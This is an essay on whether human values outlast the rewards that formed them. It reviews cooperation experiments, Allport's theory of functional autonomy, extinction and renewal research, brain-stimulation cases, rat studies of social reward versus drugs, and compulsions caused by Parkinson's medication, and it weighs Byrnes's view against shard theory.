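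Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, had already put people in similar environments. Pairs of players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 4 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. In one group, each round had a 7 in 8 chance of leading to another with the same partner. Two players who kept cooperating could each expect 4 ÷ (1 − 7/8) = 32 points. A player who always defected could expect only 5 + 7 = 12 against a partner who cooperated first and then copied that player's last move.

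In the other group, the chance of another round was 1 in 8 and a lone defector got 6 points. Steady cooperation was worth about 4.6 points and defection about 6.1, so people had good reason to defect.

After about 50 rounds, the participants played anonymous games that they would play only once. In one, they decided how much money to give to another person. Those from the cooperative environment gave more, even though they hadn't earned more than the other group, which had received larger starting payments. The result also held in an online version where the recipients were strangers who hadn't played the earlier rounds, so participants weren't just returning favours. In a second experiment, people from the cooperative environment were more willing to pay to punish selfishness.

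These experiments involved 96 and 122 people, but the researchers assigned whole sessions to an environment. The first experiment had only three sessions in each environment, so one unusual session could have greatly affected the result.

Related experiments support part of the result. *From good institutions to good norms* reports that institutions that punish meanness make people more generous but not directly more willing to punish others, a pattern Heyes uses in her account of norms. There is therefore better evidence that generosity carries over than that punishment does. Chang (2024), in *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that people who had played games that favoured cooperation later cooperated more in games where it was hard to sustain, and that the effect lasted.

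It is less clear that habit is responsible. Peysakhovich and Rand argue that people store successful behaviour as a heuristic and apply it without much thought. Their evidence is that the earlier environment had much less influence on people who did well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, which suggests these people were better at overriding a first impulse. But other evidence for intuitive cooperation has replicated poorly. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more when they had to decide quickly. FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat their findings, all of which failed.

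These failures don't refute the carry-over effect, because the 2012 experiments didn't first train people to cooperate or defect. But the failures make it more important to consider other explanations. For example, participants may have inferred from the early rounds how people normally behave in such experiments, and then followed that norm.

Researchers could test whether participants had inferred a norm or formed a habit by showing them the other group's rules and results before they decide how much to give. If they had only inferred a norm, learning that it depended on the rules of the game should remove most of the difference in generosity. If they had formed a habit, much of the difference should remain, especially when they had to decide quickly.

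## Do values outlast the rewards that formed them?

Peysakhovich and Rand's experiments measured generosity only a few minutes after the rewards for it ended. Many values seem to last for decades. A joiner may still sand the backs of drawers because his father used to praise careful work, though his father died 30 years ago and no customer will look there. If reward builds values, either something still rewards the joiner for his care or a value can survive without reward.

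### Three explanations of persistence

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that values can outlast the rewards that formed them. Most theories of his time traced every adult motive to a few instincts or bodily needs. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that motives grow out of such needs and then become independent of them. One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker, but longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a young mother who at first looks after an unwanted child only because she fears the neighbours and the law. She gradually comes to love him, and stands by him even when he grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings.

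William McDougall, who traced all motives to instincts, objected that if means could turn into motives, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives. Yet people don't grow keener on getting dressed the more they do it. Allport replied that only unfinished things motivate us. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake and loses interest once walking is easy, but people never finish with science, a craft or love, so these can keep motivating them.

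Allport's evidence for this included experiments in which people returned to interrupted tasks. A 2025 meta-analysis by Romain Ghibellini and Beat Meier confirmed that people tend to do this, but found no support for the related claim that they remember unfinished tasks better. Allport also reported that factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after it ended. By contrast, the toddlers in Warneken and Tomasello's experiment helped less once they stopped receiving cubes.

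Allport's examples are weak mainly because they show that the original reward has gone but don't rule out a new one. The mother no longer fears the neighbours, but being with her son may have been rewarding her for years.

Pope and Turner think a value can help preserve itself by influencing which rewards a person receives. Someone who cares about honesty may turn down a job that rewards lying, and so never receive the rewards that would have weakened that value. Both accept that new rewards can still change a person's values, and Turner describes "value drift" as a substantial shift in the relative influence of the shards active in everyday life.

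This defence works only against changes that people can foresee. In one of Turner's examples, Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. She starts going to church to spend time with him, finds it rewarding, and eventually converts. Turner suggests that her shards for pleasing Rick disguise the plan from the atheist shards that would oppose it. A reader objected that all her shards use the same world model, so a prediction that she will convert should be available to the atheist ones too. A simpler explanation is that Alice doesn't foresee that going to church will change her beliefs.

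Byrnes thinks most desires need continuing reward. In 2025 he proposed that a person wants to do something only if doing it has regularly led to innate reward within about a second, and still does, or if the person has another goal consciously in mind, as when someone goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes desires as constantly being revised. For example, people with depression may find that things they used to enjoy are now unpleasant, and stop wanting to do them.

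On this view, something must still be rewarding the joiner, and Byrnes would probably say it is pride. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he gives a similar explanation for how people save for months to buy a car. He says saving feels good immediately because they imagine their friends' approval or tell their friends about the plan.

One reader objected that if approval can explain saving for a car, it can explain almost anything. This is a serious problem for the rule because Byrnes counts reward that a learned predictor triggers, such as a flush of pride at a passing thought, and nobody can yet measure this in daily life. The rule would be easier to test in people who get little reward from approval, as Byrnes believes is true of sociopaths. If the rule is right, they will rarely persist with an unpleasant plan unless they keep its goal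 in mind.

The two sides disagree less than their general statements suggest. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, which is the sort of self-protection Pope and Turner describe. He also thinks the brain keeps us from unlearning some values. In his account, we learn compassion only when other people are present, so we don't learn to betray absent friends just because it benefits us. But he doesn't think people have a general urge to preserve their values. He thinks they mostly want whatever desires their friends and idols would admire, and are often happy to see their values change as they get older.

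### What happens when reward stops

The learning rule in the chocolate example implies that a learned reinforcer should soon lose its power once the reward stops, a decline psychologists call extinction. If the chime predicts a reward of 0.875 and then sounds repeatedly without chocolate, the prediction halves each time and falls below 0.001 after ten chimes.

Researchers widely accept that extinction doesn't erase what an animal has learned, according to *The computational nature of memory modification*. If it did, values would be unlikely to outlast reward for long. An extinguished response can return with time alone, after the animal gets the reward again without the cue, or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the response. Researchers have found this last effect, called renewal, in humans, rodents and pigeons, according to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons,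 not given by the environment* (2025).

Brom, Laan and colleagues (2014) tested renewal with a pleasant reward in *Extinction and Renewal of Conditioned Sexual Responses*. They taught 40 men and 62 women to expect genital vibration after a neutral picture, then showed the picture without the vibration in a different setting. Back in the first setting, people expected the vibration again, though the researchers detected no return of the genital response. Drug cravings also come back. *Minding the Gap*, a review of addiction treatment, explains that a smoker who has learned to see an ashtray without wanting a cigarette may start craving one again after a break or a single dose of nicotine.

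Extinction also requires the person to encounter the cue without the reward. In 2001, Jeffrey Grimm and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for cocaine, which came with a cue, and then kept them away from both the drug and the cue. The rats pressed more for the cue alone after two months without cocaine than after a day. Allport's sailor may therefore miss the sea partly because he never goes there. If he went sailing every weekend and was cold and bored, he might stop missing it.

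How long a learned reinforcer lasts also depends on how reliable the reward was. In 1938, Richard Bugelski stopped giving food to rats that had learned to press a lever. Rats that still heard the click that had accompanied the food pressed more than those that heard nothing, but eventually they stopped too. In 1957, Donald Zimmerman made the effect last much longer by letting water follow a buzzer only some of the time. His rats then kept pressing a lever for the buzzer alone, session after session.

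The simple learning rule predicts the opposite, because a reward that comes less often produces a lower prediction. A better explanation is that people find it harder to tell when unreliable rewards have stopped. Suppose one mother praises half of her son's drawings, and another praises one in ten. If the rate of praise hasn't changed, the chance of 20 drawings in a row without praise is about one in a million (0.5²⁰) for the first boy and about 12% (0.9²⁰) for the second. After such a run, the second boy has much less reason to think that his mother has stopped praising his drawings, so he may keep trying to please her for longer.

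These experiments show that much of what is learned from reward can last for a long time without it. But the memory can last even if the value doesn't. A former smoker who feels a brief craving in a place where he used to smoke and walks on still has the memory, but it no longer has much influence on what he does.

### A value formed in childhood

Suppose Hannah's parents praise her for practising the piano every day until she leaves home at 18. Allport would expect her to keep playing if she has come to love music and still sees room to improve. In Pope and Turner's account, she might protect her playing by renting a flat with a piano in it. Byrnes would expect her to stop unless playing, or being someone who plays, is still rewarding.

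In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that grown children also try out ways of thinking and behaving that their parents hid from them or made unappealing. He says this is how he came to have values very different from his parents'.

Twin studies partly support him. In 2009, Peter Hatemi and colleagues found that differences in teenagers' political attitudes depended on their environment, including the home they grew up in. Genes had a sizeable influence only in early adulthood, among people who had left home. In 2005, Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been as children. Shared upbringing explained 56% of the variation in religiousness in childhood but only 18% in adulthood, while the share explained by genes rose from 12% to 44%.

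This is roughly what we would expect if many childhood values depend on parents' continuing approval. But the twins in Koenig's study were recalling their childhoods, and a boy whose parents take him to church every week may never have valued it much. And if nearly all parents teach their children not to steal, the lesson could last a lifetime without showing up in twin studies.

Leaving home also changes the context. Behaviorist Book Club's *Habit and persistence* summarises a 2024 review by Mark Bouton, who found that habits weaken when the surroundings change. Hannah might stop practising in her new flat even if nothing has extinguished her wish to play. The research on renewal suggests the wish could return when she sits down at her parents' piano at Christmas.

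### Reward through a wire

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. One rat, with an electrode in a region called the septal area, pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the researchers turned the current off, it almost stopped pressing. Even this extreme reward had not produced a lasting habit, which fits Byrnes's rule better than Allport's.

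Direct stimulation of the brain's reward system can also override urgent needs. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Some chose the stimulation until they starved. Rats presumably can't foresee starvation, though, so we can learn little from this about whether people would use foresight to refuse the stimulation.

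Pope and Turner predict that values would outlast the rewards that formed them, because they think people value things like juice and friends rather than reward itself. A few people have been able to trigger reward directly by stimulating their own brains. In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a brain stimulator to a young gay man in a now notorious attempt to change his sexual orientation. The man pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took the device away.

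In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The current also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged other people to limit her access to the device, but she soon demanded it back.

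Her other values evidently hadn't disappeared. She tried to defend them, much like the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle, but didn't succeed for long. In 2012, Matthis Synofzik and colleagues described a milder case, a man with an electrode in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. The happiness he felt at the highest setting was too much for him, but he later asked his doctors to turn the current up a little from the level they had chosen.

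We can't infer how most people would react from a few patients, especially ones who were ill or in pain and may have found unusually little reward in ordinary life. Pressing a button also doesn't prove that the current feels good. Another of Heath's patients, who had several buttons, most often pressed one that gave him the frustrating feeling that he was about to remember something. But these cases do show that people who have tried direct reward won't necessarily give it up, even if they have other values.

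Most people who say they would refuse electrical stimulation of their reward circuit have only imagined the choice. The best-known version of the question is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give a person any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine instead that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. He didn't tell them what their real lives were like, and 46% chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in therefore seems to come from attachment to the life one already has. The machine also simulates a whole life, which is very different from electrically stimulating the reward circuit.

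A defender of shard theory could reply that trying something once need not destroy a person's other values. *peligrietzer's shortform* gives the example of taking ketamine before studying maths. The drug may be very rewarding, but the person also learns what it leads to, and strong existing shards may oppose those effects. A new shard that has been rewarded only once would be too weak to override them.

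Whether this works depends on how much one reward can change a person's values. Suppose a woman's existing values give a drug a weight of −6, and the drug's pull starts at 0 and moves halfway from its current level to 10 with each use. After one use the pull is 5 and the total is −1, so she declines a second dose. If friends talk her into it anyway, the pull rises to 7.5 and the total to +1.5, and from then on she wants the drug. If a stronger drug moved the pull 80% of the way to 10, one use would be enough, because the total would be 8 − 6 = +2.

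### Drugs or company

Olds and Milner's rats had little else to do in their boxes. Rats given an alternative to drugs behaved very differently. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes an experiment in which 94% of rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to an injection of cocaine, even after trying both many times.

Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues tested whether company would have the same effect in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018). *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* explains that the rats first lived in pairs. One of each pair learned to press a lever for access to a partner, and later chose between company and a drug. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary by NIDA, the US drug research institute where the team worked, reports that the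 rats gave up both drugs to spend time with another rat. They did so regardless of the dose or their score on a scale modelled on the criteria for human addiction. Choosing company also prevented the growth in craving that rats usually show after weeks without methamphetamine.

The team later repeated the experiment with cocaine. According to *What does a dollar mean to you?*, every rat chose company every time unless the researchers delayed it considerably or punished the rat for choosing it. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) reports that time with young rats reduced later cocaine and heroin seeking. Rats also worked to reactivate the neurons that this company had activated, so the company seems to have been rewarding in itself.

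These results are good evidence that drugs don't automatically overpower every other motive. They are weaker evidence that animals act to protect their values, because the rats were choosing between two immediate rewards. If a rat turned down heroin because it foresaw the harm to its friendships, a short wait for its friend shouldn't put it off. A simpler explanation is that the rats found company more rewarding than heroin, and that delay made company less appealing.

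People also seem to give up drugs more easily when their surroundings change. Lee Robins studied American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam, and found that only about 5% were addicted again within a year of coming home. They had left behind the places and people they associated with heroin, and had families and jobs to return to. But some people lose their families and jobs because of drugs and still can't stop. *Friend of the Devil*, a review of social influences on drug use, describes drugs prevailing over natural rewards as a central feature of late-stage human addiction.

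### New urges from a Parkinson's drug

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons. Drugs called dopamine agonists make up for some of the loss by activating dopamine receptors directly. They help with movement, but some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, often with no history of such compulsions.

*The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease* cites estimates that between 3.5% and 58.3% of patients have these behaviours. The estimates vary partly because researchers count different behaviours. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one such behaviour. Binge eating was the most common at 23.2%, followed by compulsive shopping (15.1%) and excessive devotion to hobbies (14.7%), while 4.2% gambled pathologically. In *Contributing Factors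 and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) screened 470 patients in Luxembourg with a single question and found such a problem in 15.4% of those on dopamine agonists and 6.9% of the rest.

The patients in these studies weren't assigned to the drugs at random. But people who take dopamine agonists for restless legs develop the same urges, so Parkinson's disease can't be the whole explanation. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) links the urges to the drugs' effects on the dopamine pathway that includes the lower striatum.

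The urges usually fade when patients take less of the drug. *Progress of non-motor symptoms in early-onset Parkinson's disease* reports that lowering the dose is usually enough to help. In 2008, Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues followed up 15 patients with these disorders, 12 of whom had stopped taking their agonist or greatly reduced the dose. All 12 had improved, and 10 no longer met the criteria for a disorder. In the PRISM survey, most of the behaviours were more common in patients who were taking an agonist than in those who had stopped. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 patients for up to five years and found in 2018 that the urges went away gradually after patients stopped taking the drug.

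A patient who gambles because of a tablet for stiffness may do so for years, and win often enough to keep going, yet the motive usually doesn't become independent of the drug. This favours Byrnes's view over Allport's. It also counts somewhat against the idea that people's values lead them to resist changes to those values. Some thrifty people lost their savings, presumably because neither they nor their families foresaw that the drug could make them gamble.

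This test is inconclusive, though, because besides strengthening whatever leads to reward, the drug may also amplify existing wants for as long as it is in the body, as κ does in Zhang and colleagues' equation. If so, a patient who stops taking it would lose the urge without unlearning anything. The gradual recovery suggests that learning plays some part, since amplification alone should end soon after the drug leaves the body. But doctors often reduce the dose slowly, which would also make recovery gradual.

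These urges are values by Pope and Turner's broad definition, because they influence decisions in particular contexts, but most of them probably aren't values in the ordinary sense. If a man gambles while taking one of these drugs, is ashamed of it, and stops when his prescription changes, he hasn't come to care about gambling. Hobbies are harder to classify. Some patients take up painting on these drugs and love it. If one of them is still painting years after he stops taking the drug, painting has become one of his values, even though the drug caused the initial urge.
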